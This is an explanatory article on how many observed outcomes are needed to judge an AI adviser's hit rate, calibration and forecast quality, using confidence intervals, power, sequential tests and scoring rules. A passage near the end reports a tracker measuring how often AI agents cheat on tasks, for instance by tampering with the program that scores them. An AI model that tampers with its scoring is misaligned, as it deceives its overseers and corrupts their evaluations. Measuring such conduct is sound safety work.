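# How many observed outcomes a person needs to learn an AI's reliability

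## What it means to learn how reliable an AI adviser is

A person can learn how far to trust an AI adviser by checking its advice against what turns out to be true. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions about tax rules, later looks up all 20 answers, and finds that the chatbot got 18 right. Each of the 20 is an observed outcome, a case in which the person sees both the advice and the truth. The chatbot's score is 90%, but a score based on 20 questions depends partly on luck. A chatbot that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 18 or more out of 20 about one time in five, and one that is right 95% of the time will get 18 or fewer about one time in four.

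Statisticians express this doubt as a confidence interval, a range of long-run rates that fit the observed score. For right-or-wrong answers a good choice is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. If a share p of n answers was right, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this comes to 0.836 ± 0.137, or roughly 70% to 97%. Ten times as many outcomes with the same score, 180 right out of 200, would narrow the range to 85% to 93%.

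The simpler formula in most textbooks, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103% for the same 20 answers, though a rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 right answers out of 20, it gives exactly 100%, implying no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated AI evaluations in which they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval did well at small sizes too. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong data on fewer than 100 cases, and the paper's accompanying software prints no statistics for fewer than 15.

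The "95%" means that if many people each tested an adviser on 20 questions and computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Many people read it as a 95% chance that the rate lies in this particular range, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such misreadings even among people with advanced statistical training. The mistake does little harm here, because someone who starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely and uses Bayes' rule to update on 18 right answers and 2 wrong ones also gets a 95% range of about 70% to 97%. Both calculations assume that the 20 questions are unrelated to one another and resemble the ones the person will ask next. Twenty questions about the same tax form provide less evidence than 20 unrelated ones.

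### The evidence and the person

How many outcomes a person needs is both a statistical question and a psychological one, and the two are easily confused. The statistical question is how much an ideal statistician could conclude from the outcomes. The psychological question is what a person who sees the same outcomes comes to believe, and how that person then acts. Someone may trust an adviser fully after three good answers, or may still distrust it after fifty.

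Few studies have examined how people learn an AI's reliability from outcomes. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed 74 studies of people working with AI. Only 10 included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case, and only three of those 10 looked at how people's use of the AI changed over the session. The median number of trials was 30. After seeing 27 right answers in 30 trials, even an ideal statistician would be left with a range of 74% to 97% for the AI's accuracy, so a participant who is still unsure of the AI at the end of such a session may be reading the evidence correctly.

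People may learn nothing about an AI adviser's reliability from conversations whose outcomes they never see, however many they have. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants adjusted to the quality of an adviser's help only when the experimenters told them the right answers. When participants were not told, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial persuaded them as well as one that had always been right.

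### Four things a person might want to know

"Reliable" covers several properties, and an adviser can have some of them without the others.

The hit rate is the share of an adviser's answers that are right. Calibration is how closely an adviser's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so a well-calibrated adviser is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which stated confidence exceeds the hit rate. Resolution is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Machine-learning researchers usually call this discrimination. Slant is error that leans in one direction, for instance towards a product, a party or the user's own view.

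In an invented example, a kitchen appliance company runs two AI advisers. Each answers the same 100 questions about which of two appliances will last longer. Every question compares one of the company's appliances with another maker's, and the company's appliance lasts longer in exactly 50 of them.

| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Stated confidence | 80% every time | 95% on 50 questions, 80% on the other 50 |
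| Right at each level | 80 of 100 | 45 of 50 at "95%", 35 of 50 at "80%" |
| Calibration | exact | overconfident, by 5 and 10 points |
| Resolution | none | some: 90% right against 70% right |
| Wrong answers that favour the company | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

A and B have the same hit rate. A's stated confidence matches that rate exactly, but it never changes, so it doesn't help a person decide which answers to double-check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. B's percentages are too high, but they do help a person decide what to double-check, because 15 of B's 20 mistakes are among the answers marked 80%.

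A common measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a random right answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and B scores about 0.66. In the published work that Yona and colleagues reviewed, language models answering factual questions mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85. At those scores, the confidence levels of right and wrong answers still overlap a lot. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the errors to 5% meant withholding 52% of the right answers.

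The same two measures also apply to the person. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) finds that the confidence of people who read a model's explanations is generally worse calibrated than the model's own confidence.

None of these measures can reveal slant, because none records the direction of an error. B is right on 48 of the 50 questions where the company's appliance is better, but on only 32 of the 50 where the rival's is. A buyer can therefore rely more on B's recommendations of the rival's appliance, which are right 32 times out of 34, than on its recommendations of the company's own, which are right 48 times out of 66.

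### Scoring a stated probability

When an adviser gives probabilities, a person can grade each one against its outcome using the Brier score or the log score, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to what happened.

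Suppose an adviser gives an answer with 80% confidence. If the answer is right, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the log score is −ln 0.8 = 0.22. If it is wrong, the Brier score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 and the log score is −ln 0.2 = 1.61, because the adviser gave only 20% to what happened. The two scores differ most over confident mistakes. If the adviser is wrong at 99% confidence instead of 80%, the Brier score rises only from 0.64 to 0.98, while the log score rises from 1.61 to 4.61. At 100%, the log score for a wrong answer is infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, likens this to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result and is out of the game.

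With three or more possible results, the log and Brier scores can rank forecasters differently. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana at football. One forecaster had given 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and another had given 55%, 45% and 0%. The second forecaster does better on the log score because they gave the win a higher probability. The first does slightly better on the Brier score, which also counts how the remaining probability was spread over the results that didn't happen. This effect disappears when there are only two possible results.

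Published scores do not all use the same scale. MacKay reverses the signs so that higher is better, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the worst possible score was 2 instead of 1. The ten real rain forecasts in his paper score 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on the one defined above. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, or 0.21 on the one above.

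Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). For example, if an answer has an 80% chance of being right, an adviser that states 80% can expect a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, where lower is better. Stating 95% raises the expected score to 0.1825, and stating 100% raises it to 0.20.

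An average Brier score mixes calibration with resolution, but it splits cleanly into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that each part of the decomposition is a score or a difference between two scores. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the overall hit rate, b, and it equals b(1 − b). Reliability is how much the adviser's score would improve if each stated probability were replaced with the hit rate observed when the adviser stated it. The name is unfortunate because a large reliability term means poor calibration. Resolution is how much better these corrected probabilities score than always stating b.

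For adviser A, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the other two parts are zero, so the score is 0.16. For B, the hit rates of 90% and 70% each differ from the overall 80% by 0.1, so resolution is 0.01. B's stated figures differ from its hit rates by 0.05 on half the questions and by 0.10 on the other half, so reliability is (0.0025 + 0.01)/2 = 0.00625. B's score is 0.16 − 0.01 + 0.00625 = 0.15625, slightly better than A's, because separating good answers from doubtful ones lowers B's score by more than its overconfidence raises it.

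B could also score better without any new knowledge. If a user reads its "95%" as 90% and its "80%" as 70%, the score falls to 0.15. Zhu and Ebert, writing on weather forecasts, explain that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. *Learning to Trust* (2026) examines whether people can learn from experience to make such corrections in their heads, and notes that if they can, designers could release less well calibrated systems.

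Splitting the Brier score this way requires a reasonably long record. If an adviser gives 20 answers with 20 different percentages, the hit rate at each percentage is either 0% or 100%, so the formula attributes the whole Brier score to poor calibration, however well calibrated the adviser is. The usual remedy is to group similar percentages, which requires several outcomes in each group.

### False alarms and power

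A person deciding between two views of an adviser needs a rule fixed in advance. Suppose someone will rely on a chatbot only if its hit rate is above 70%, and decides to accept it if at least 18 of 20 answers are right. The rule can fail in two ways. If the true hit rate is only 70%, the chatbot will still pass by luck 3.5% of the time. This is a false alarm, because the person sees a difference that isn't there. If the true hit rate is 90%, the chatbot will pass 68% of the time and be wrongly rejected the other 32%, which are misses.

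The significance level is the highest chance of a false alarm that a person will tolerate. Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference, which is 68% in this example. If the adviser's true hit rate were 80%, the same rule would have a power of only 21%. Requiring only 17 right answers would raise the power for a 90% adviser to 87%, but also raise the false-alarm rate to 11%. With the adviser and the target fixed, a person can improve both figures together only by observing more outcomes, or more informative ones.

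A 5% significance test for a difference in either direction rejects exactly the hit rates outside the matching 95% confidence interval. The rule of 18 tests in only one direction, so it can reject 70% even though the Wilson interval barely includes it.

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, the level that the psychologist Jacob Cohen used for the sample-size tables in *A power primer* (1992). All sample sizes below follow this standard unless they state another. Under it, a false alarm counts as four times as serious as a miss, as the teaching page *Power analysis* points out, and someone choosing an adviser may have good reason to weigh the two differently. The 20 outcomes in the example are too few to meet this standard, even for telling a 90% adviser from a 70% one.

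### Why there is no single number

According to Cohen, any three of sample size, significance level, power and the size of the difference determine the fourth. The number of outcomes a person needs can therefore be determined only once the other three are fixed.

The size of the difference usually depends on the alternative. If the person with the 18 right answers would otherwise ask a friend who is right 60% of the time, 20 outcomes are enough, because the whole range from 70% to 97% lies above 60%. If the alternative is an accountant who is right 85% of the time, the same 20 outcomes don't show which adviser is more reliable, because 85% lies within that range.

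What the person records also matters. They will never tell adviser A from adviser B by counting only right answers, because the two have the same hit rate. If they also note which product each wrong answer favoured, they have a strong hint that the advisers differ after the 100 questions in the table, because 18 of B's 20 errors favoured the same product.

The number of outcomes a person needs to see also depends on the stakes. For film recommendations, the difference between 70% and 97% reliability hardly matters, so a person can start relying on the adviser at once and correct course later. For drug doses, the worry is a rare and serious error, and it takes many outcomes to show that such errors are rare enough. After 300 outcomes without one, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is still about one in a hundred.

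## Telling advisers apart by counting right and wrong answers

A person can't easily tell from ten answers whether an adviser is right 90% of the time or only 80%. The 80% adviser makes twice as many mistakes on average, but over ten answers that means two mistakes instead of one. With some luck, an 80% adviser gets at least nine out of ten right, and this happens 38% of the time.

The calculations below assume that the adviser's hit rate stays constant and that outcomes are independent, so one right answer does not change the chance that the next is right. The end of the section covers outcomes that are not independent.

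### One adviser against a fixed standard

The scores of an adviser with hit rate p vary from one batch of n questions to the next. Their standard deviation around p, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.4/√n for the 80% adviser and 0.3/√n for the 90% adviser.

The person needs a pass mark that an 80% adviser rarely reaches and a 90% adviser usually does. To keep false alarms to 5%, the mark has to lie 1.645 standard errors above 80%, because 5% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. For 80% power, it has to lie 0.842 standard errors below 90%. One mark meets both conditions when

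0.8 + 1.645 × 0.4/√n = 0.9 − 0.842 × 0.3/√n

This gives √n = (0.658 + 0.253)/0.1 = 9.1, so n is about 83. The pass mark is 87.2%, so an adviser needs at least 73 right answers out of 83. The normal approximation is good here. By the exact binomial probabilities, an 80% adviser passes 4.1% of the time and a 90% adviser 79.5%.

For any standard p₀ and any better hit rate p₁, the same steps give

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

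A score below the pass mark does not prove that an adviser's hit rate is 80%. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for retesting AI agents after a change, therefore allows three verdicts. An agent passes if its whole Wilson interval lies above the standard and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". With a standard of 85%, the verdict on an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs is still inconclusive after 50 runs (interval 79% to 96%) and after 100 (83% to 94%). The agent passes after 200 runs, when the interval starts at 85.1%.

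### Two advisers on separate questions

Often a person knows neither hit rate and wants to find out which of two advisers is better. If each adviser answers its own set of n questions, both scores are subject to luck, and the standard error of the difference is √((0.16 + 0.09)/n), or 0.5/√n. The person also doesn't know in advance which adviser will come out ahead, so the 5% risk of a false alarm has to cover both directions, which raises 1.645 to 1.96. The count becomes

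n = (1.96 × 0.505 + 0.842 × 0.5)² / 0.1² ≈ 199 for each adviser

The 0.505 is √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15), the spread if both advisers were right 85% of the time. The person needs 398 outcomes in all. Someone who only wants to know whether a new adviser beats the old one can use a one-sided test, which needs 157 outcomes for each adviser.

| Hit rates to tell apart | One adviser against a standard | Two advisers, outcomes for each |
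|---|---|---|
| 70% and 90% | 26 | 62 |
| 80% and 90% | 83 | 199 |
| 80% and 85% | 368 | 906 |
| 80% and 82.5% | 1,530 | 3,826 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the count, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The factor would be exactly four if the spread of the scores stayed the same, but it is about 4.5 from the second row to the third because an 85% adviser's score varies more than a 90% adviser's.

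*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses a formula of this kind for the same question. It also corrects for the added risk of false alarms when there are more than two advisers. Comparing every pair of five chatbots takes ten tests, and each one could give a false alarm. Holm's correction, one of two that the library offers, tests the most striking difference at the 0.5% level instead of 5%. At that level, telling 80% accuracy from 90% takes 338 outcomes for each adviser.

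### Two advisers on the same questions

A person can avoid collecting many of these outcomes by asking both advisers the same questions. An adviser that happens to get easy questions looks better than it is, but in this paired comparison neither adviser can get an easier set than the other.

Suppose that both advisers are right on 78% of the questions and both wrong on 8%. The better one alone is right on 12%, and the other alone on 2%. Their hit rates are then 90% and 80%, as before. Score each question +1 if only the better adviser is right, −1 if only the other is, and 0 if they do equally well. The average score is 0.10, and its variance per question is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, against 0.25 for separate questions. The paired standard error in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) is the square root of this variance divided by n. The count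 falls to

n = (1.96 √0.14 + 0.842 √0.13)² / 0.1² ≈ 108 questions

The advisers will disagree on only about 15 of the 108 questions, and the test result depends on those 15. Because that number is so small, an exact test requires somewhat more than 108 questions.

Asking both advisers the same questions helps more when their mistakes overlap more. If the worse adviser fails on every question that the better one fails on, plus some others, 77 questions are enough. If their mistakes are unrelated, the test takes 202 questions, about as many per adviser as with separate questions, but the person has to look up only 202 right answers instead of 398. Language models tend to get the same questions wrong, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which paired analysis was several times more powerful.

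### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Few people plan 83 outcomes and wait for the last one before deciding. They look at the score as it grows and stop when it seems clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the risk of a false alarm, because each look can produce a significant result by chance. Someone who tests at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 outcomes, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 14% chance of a false alarm. One remedy, which the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed in 1977, is to use the same stricter level at every look, about 1.6% for five looks.

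Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's sequential method to a benchmark of 14,400 questions for models that interpret images. They compared 1,000 pairs of models drawn from the top 50, checking the results after each batch. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually needed no more than 40% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically needed all of them. A fixed sample of 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs, while the sequential method, which could continue testing close pairs, separated 76%.

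Even the plan of 83 outcomes can sometimes stop early. After the eleventh wrong answer, an adviser can no longer reach 73 right answers, so the verdict is certain and stopping changes neither error rate. An 80% adviser gives its eleventh wrong answer after 55 outcomes on average. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, extend the idea to verdicts that are only nearly certain. At each step they treat the remaining outcomes as missing data and calculate the probability that the full test would end in a rejection. They stop once that probability is high enough.

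The statistician Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out a method that needs fewer observations, on average, to choose between two fixed hypotheses. The person keeps a running total, starting at zero, and adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio after each answer. A right answer is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 times as likely from a 90% adviser as from an 80% one, so it adds 0.118. A wrong answer is half as likely, so it subtracts 0.693.

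The error rates determine where to stop. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the person accepts the 90% hypothesis when the total reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, and the 80% hypothesis when it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.

One wrong answer cancels the evidence from about six right ones. Twenty-four right answers in a row are enough to conclude that an adviser is right 90% of the time rather than 80%. With one mistake, it takes 30 right answers, and with two, it takes 36. A third mistake within the first seven answers is enough to conclude that the adviser is right 80% of the time.

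### Information per outcome

The expected length of Wald's test depends on how quickly the total moves. If the adviser is really at 90%, one outcome adds on average

0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.0367

The information per outcome is the average amount that one outcome adds to the log likelihood ratio in favour of the true hypothesis. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, this is 0.0444.

The average number of outcomes equals the average total at the stopping point divided by the average step. *Average sample number*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, explains this result, which is known as Wald's lemma. For a 90% adviser, the test ends at 2.77 with 80% probability and at −1.56 with 20% probability, an average of 1.91, so it takes about 1.91/0.0367 = 52 outcomes on average. For an 80% adviser, the same calculation gives 1.34/0.0444, or about 30. A fixed test with the same error rates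 takes 83 in both cases.

The true averages are a few outcomes higher because the formula assumes that the total stops exactly on a boundary, whereas a wrong answer moves it by 0.69 and usually carries it past the lower boundary. Individual tests also vary in length, and some can take well over 83 outcomes. Still, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer outcomes on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

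The savings matter most when each outcome is expensive. Bhardwaj gives the example of a company that checks an AI agent on 50 tasks with 100 runs each. At $5 to $15 a run, the check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

Close comparisons take so long because each outcome carries little information. An outcome carries only 0.0084 when the choice is between an 85% adviser and an 80% one, less than a quarter of the 0.0367 in the original example. If a 90% adviser might instead be as bad as 60%, each outcome carries 0.226, about six times as much as in the original example.

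### Starting from a prior belief

So far the person has started with no opinion about the adviser. In practice people have already formed one from using other chatbots, reading reviews or hearing a friend's complaints. Bayesian statistics represents this opinion as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the adviser's possible hit rates. For right-or-wrong answers, the usual choice of prior is a beta distribution.

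A beta prior has two parameters, a and b, which work like a right answers and b wrong ones that the person has already seen. After R right and W wrong answers, the new distribution is a beta with parameters a + R and b + W, and the person's estimate of the hit rate is

(a + R) / (a + b + R + W)

The sum a + b measures how strong the prior is. A prior that treats every hit rate as equally likely has a = b = 1, so it carries only as much weight as two observed outcomes.

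Now suppose three people start with different expectations of an adviser whose hit rate is 80%, and each sees it give 66 right answers out of 83. The first starts with no opinion (a = b = 1) and ends with an estimate of 79%. The second expected 90%, with a weight of ten outcomes (a = 9, b = 1), and ends at 81%. The third also expected 90%, but with a weight of 100 outcomes (a = 90, b = 10), and still estimates 85%.

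If a person's prior has the weight of 100 outcomes, their estimate moves halfway to the truth after 100 new ones. If the prior estimate is 90% and the true rate is 80%, bringing the estimate down to 81% takes 900 new outcomes, or 90 if the prior has the weight of only ten. A strong prior that happens to be right greatly reduces the number of outcomes the person needs. It therefore matters whether the earlier experience deserves its weight, since a hundred checked answers from last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

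Prior opinions delay Wald's test in a similar way. Someone who is 90% sure that the adviser is the worse of the two starts with a running total of ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. If the adviser is actually right 90% of the time, this person needs about 60 outcomes (2.2/0.0367) to reach even odds.

Beta distributions also work for comparing two advisers. Bhardwaj uses one for an agent's old version and another for the new version, and calculates the probability that the new version is worse by more than a chosen margin. Many people find such a probability easier to use than a significance level because it is what they wanted to know.

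### Rare failures

If an adviser makes serious errors, such as recommending the wrong drug dose, at a rate r, the chance of seeing none in n outcomes is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

To show that an adviser fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a person therefore needs about 3,000 outcomes without a failure. At five checked answers a day, that takes 20 months. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 outcomes, and two raise it to 6,300.

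An adviser that only just meets the standard will probably not pass. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 13,400.

Showing that an adviser is not safe enough is much quicker, because the person can stop at the first failure. With a limit of 3,000 outcomes, the formula in *Average sample number* gives an average of 100 outcomes for an adviser that fails once in 100 cases and about 950 for an adviser that fails once in 1,000.

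When failures are rare, each success provides very little evidence. If an adviser fails once in 10,000 cases and the alternative is that it fails once in 1,000, the information per outcome is 0.0007, about 1/55 of the value in the example comparing 80% with 90%. Choosing cases where the adviser is more likely to fail can considerably reduce the number of outcomes needed.

### When outcomes are related

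Published safety scores often measure rare failures with a small set of test cases. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

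If these were the true rates, it would take about 400 independent runs of each model to tell the two apart. The formula for separate questions gives about 340, but it uses a normal approximation that is poor for small counts, and the better model would cheat only about three times in 340 runs. A standard correction for this raises the figure to about 400. By contrast, ten runs of each would usually be enough to tell GPT-6.2 Astra from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of its runs.

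Repeated runs of the same scenario are probably not independent. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. A model that finds a tempting shortcut in one run will probably find it again in the next, so the second run adds less evidence than a run of a new scenario would.

Statisticians use the intraclass correlation, ρ, to measure how similar the outcomes of repeated runs of one scenario are. It is 0 if those outcomes differ as much as outcomes from different scenarios, and 1 if they are always the same. With m runs of each scenario, the effective sample size is the total number of runs divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

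Repeating the same tasks can add little information. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models edited code on 36 tasks with 13 repeats each, giving 468 paired comparisons per model. The design effects ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 comparisons carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. At a design effect of 12.4, the repeats added almost nothing to the 36 tasks. For one model, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 34.9 points or more, so it could neither establish nor rule out the 27.6-point effect it found.

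However many times Gray Swan repeats 25 scenarios, the effective sample size cannot exceed 25/ρ. It could reach 340 only if ρ were below about 0.07, and the lowest value in the code-editing experiment was about 0.12. At ρ = 0.5, even a thousand runs of each scenario would be equivalent to only 50 independent runs. A tester who wants to know how a model behaves in general therefore learns more from new scenarios than from more repeats. Each repeat counts as an independent run only if the tester wants to know just how the model behaves in those 25 scenarios.

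The published uncertainty is consistent with a modest effective sample. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would produce. With 140 runs per model, a test would have only about a 43% chance of detecting a difference between 0.8% and 4.1%. A paired analysis might have a better chance, since all the models were tested on the same scenarios.

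Ignoring such relationships makes results look more certain than they are. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small. A standard error that is 40% too small has the same effect as counting every outcome 2.8 times, and one that is 60% too small has the same effect as counting it more than six times.

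The same arithmetic applies to a person's own checks. Suppose someone tests a chatbot with 100 tax questions, five about each of 20 forms, and ρ is 0.25. The design effect is 2, so the 100 questions give as much information as 50 independent ones. To tell a 90% adviser from an 80% one, which takes 83 independent outcomes, the person would need 166 questions at five per form, or 83 if each was about a different form.

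## Telling advisers apart by Brier and log scores

When an adviser states probabilities, counting its right answers discards much of the evidence. Suppose one chatbot gives a flight a 60% chance of being late and another gives it 80%. Both are predicting a late flight, so if their forecasts differ only in this way, their hit rates stay equal however many flights a person checks. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls such counting "an extremely inefficient procedure for comparing prediction ability". The Brier and log scores distinguish 60% from 80%, but a person still needs hundreds of outcomes to tell good probabilities from slightly worse ones, because luck affects the scores more than skill does over a short record.

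### Luck and skill in one score

Write p for the true probability of an event, q for the adviser's forecast and X for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. MacKay splits the Brier score of a single forecast into three parts. With lower scores better, the identity is

(q − X)² = p(1 − p) + (1 − 2q)(X − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the event's own uncertainty, which is the same for every adviser. The term with X is luck, which averages zero in the long run but can raise or lower the score on any one question. The term (q − p)² is the lasting penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only for an adviser who states p exactly.

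Suppose flights on some route are late half the time and an adviser always says 60%. The ten-point error raises the adviser's Brier score by an average of 0.1² = 0.01 per flight, compared with a perfect adviser who says 50%. The perfect adviser scores 0.25 either way, while the first adviser scores 0.16 when the flight is late and 0.36 when it is on time. On a single flight, luck therefore moves the difference between their scores 0.1 above or below its average, which is ten times the effect of the error.

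The effect of luck on the difference between the advisers' average scores is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. After 100 questions it is typically 0.01, the same as the average penalty for the 60% adviser's error, and MacKay puts that adviser's chance of beating the perfect one at 16%. After 400 questions the chance is still about 2%.

### How many questions it takes

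If both advisers answer the same questions, a person can subtract one score from the other, and the term p(1 − p) cancels. Suppose one adviser always states the true probability p and the other states p + d. On one question their Brier scores differ by

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X)

Since X averages p, the mean difference is d². The standard deviation is 2d√(p(1 − p)), and the standard error after n questions is this figure divided by √n. As with hit rates, a 5% test in both directions with 80% power needs a mean difference of 1.96 + 0.842 = 2.80 standard errors. This gives

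n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p)/d²

The count is the same if the worse adviser's forecasts are sometimes too high by d and sometimes too low by d. The top row below gives the count for events with a true probability of 50%.

| What the person wants | 20-point error | 10-point error | 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show which of two advisers is better | 196 | 785 | 3,140 |
| To have the better adviser ahead 95% of the time | 68 | 271 | 1,082 |
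| To show that one adviser's forecast is off | 49 | 196 | 785 |

In the earlier example, it took only about 108 shared questions to detect a ten-point gap in hit rate. A ten-point error in a probability is harder to detect because it changes only how the adviser describes the events, and most outcomes fit both the wrong probability and the right one.

The middle row suits someone who has to choose one of the two advisers and has no initial reason to favour either. That person can follow whichever is ahead. With a ten-point error, the better adviser is ahead 84% of the time after 100 questions and 95% of the time after 271.

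For the same forecast error, telling two advisers apart takes fewer questions when the events are nearly certain or nearly impossible, because the outcomes vary less. If the true probability is 90% and the worse adviser says 80%, the number of questions falls from 785 to 283.

Nobody knows p, so nobody can calculate the standard deviation exactly, but MacKay notes that 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1. If the forecasts of two advisers typically differ by δ, the standard error of the difference in their average scores is therefore at most δ/√n. For forecasts that differ by about ten percentage points on 100 questions, the standard error is at most 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is good evidence of a real difference. But even a perfect adviser would lead a rival who is ten points off by only 0.01 on average, and would lead by more than 0.02 after 100 questions only about one time in six.

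MacKay's department predicts football tournaments for fun, and nobody there has had a lead that large under Brier scoring. MacKay won the 2010 World Cup contest, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002. In both tournaments scored this way, first and third place were less than 0.01 apart, and MacKay concludes that each winner probably got lucky.

Rewarding only first place also distorts the forecasts. Near the end of a contest, someone in second or third place is more likely to win by exaggerating than by stating honest probabilities, even under a proper score. MacKay, who was leading with a few games left, instead entered more cautious probabilities than the ones already calculated. Collecting every forecast before the contest starts removes the temptation to adjust forecasts to the standings.

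### Why a comparison costs more than a check

The bottom row of the table needs a quarter as many outcomes as the top row because it covers showing that the 60% forecast is off, while the top row covers showing that the 50% adviser is better. Suppose again that one adviser says 50%, which is the true rate, and the other says 60%. If flights were late 55% of the time, the midpoint, both would earn the same average Brier score. Showing that the 50% adviser is better therefore means ruling out 55%, which is five points from the truth. Showing that the 60% forecast is off means ruling out 60%, which is ten points away, and doubling the distance cuts the number of outcomes needed to a quarter.

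Testing whether an adviser is calibrated takes fewer outcomes than comparing two advisers, but it doesn't tell a person which one to follow. An adviser who says 60% when the true probability is 50% is wrong, but may still be better than one who says 70%.

That last comparison takes only 87 outcomes because the halfway point between 60% and 70% is 65%, which is 15 points from the truth. Two advisers who err in the same direction are much easier to rank than two whose forecasts lie close to the truth on either side of it. If one says 45% and the other 60%, the halfway point is 52.5% and the comparison takes about 3,140 outcomes, even though the forecasts are further apart.

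### Brier or log

If two advisers each repeat their own forecast on every question, their Brier and log scores both depend on the outcomes only through the share of events that happened. For a fixed false-alarm rate, the two scores therefore give a person exactly the same test of whether the true probability is 50% or 60%.

The two scores can disagree about which forecast is nearer the truth when neither is exact. The Brier score measures nearness as the plain distance between probabilities, so its break-even point is always halfway. The log score responds to ratios, and its break-even point lies closer to the more extreme forecast. For forecasts of 90% and 99%, the Brier score breaks even when 94.5% of the events happen and the log score when 96% do. The number of questions for 80% power changes accordingly:

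| True probability | Other adviser says | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 785 | 775 |
| 80% | 90% | 502 | 419 |
| 90% | 99% | 349 | 195 |
| 90% | 80% | 283 | 345 |

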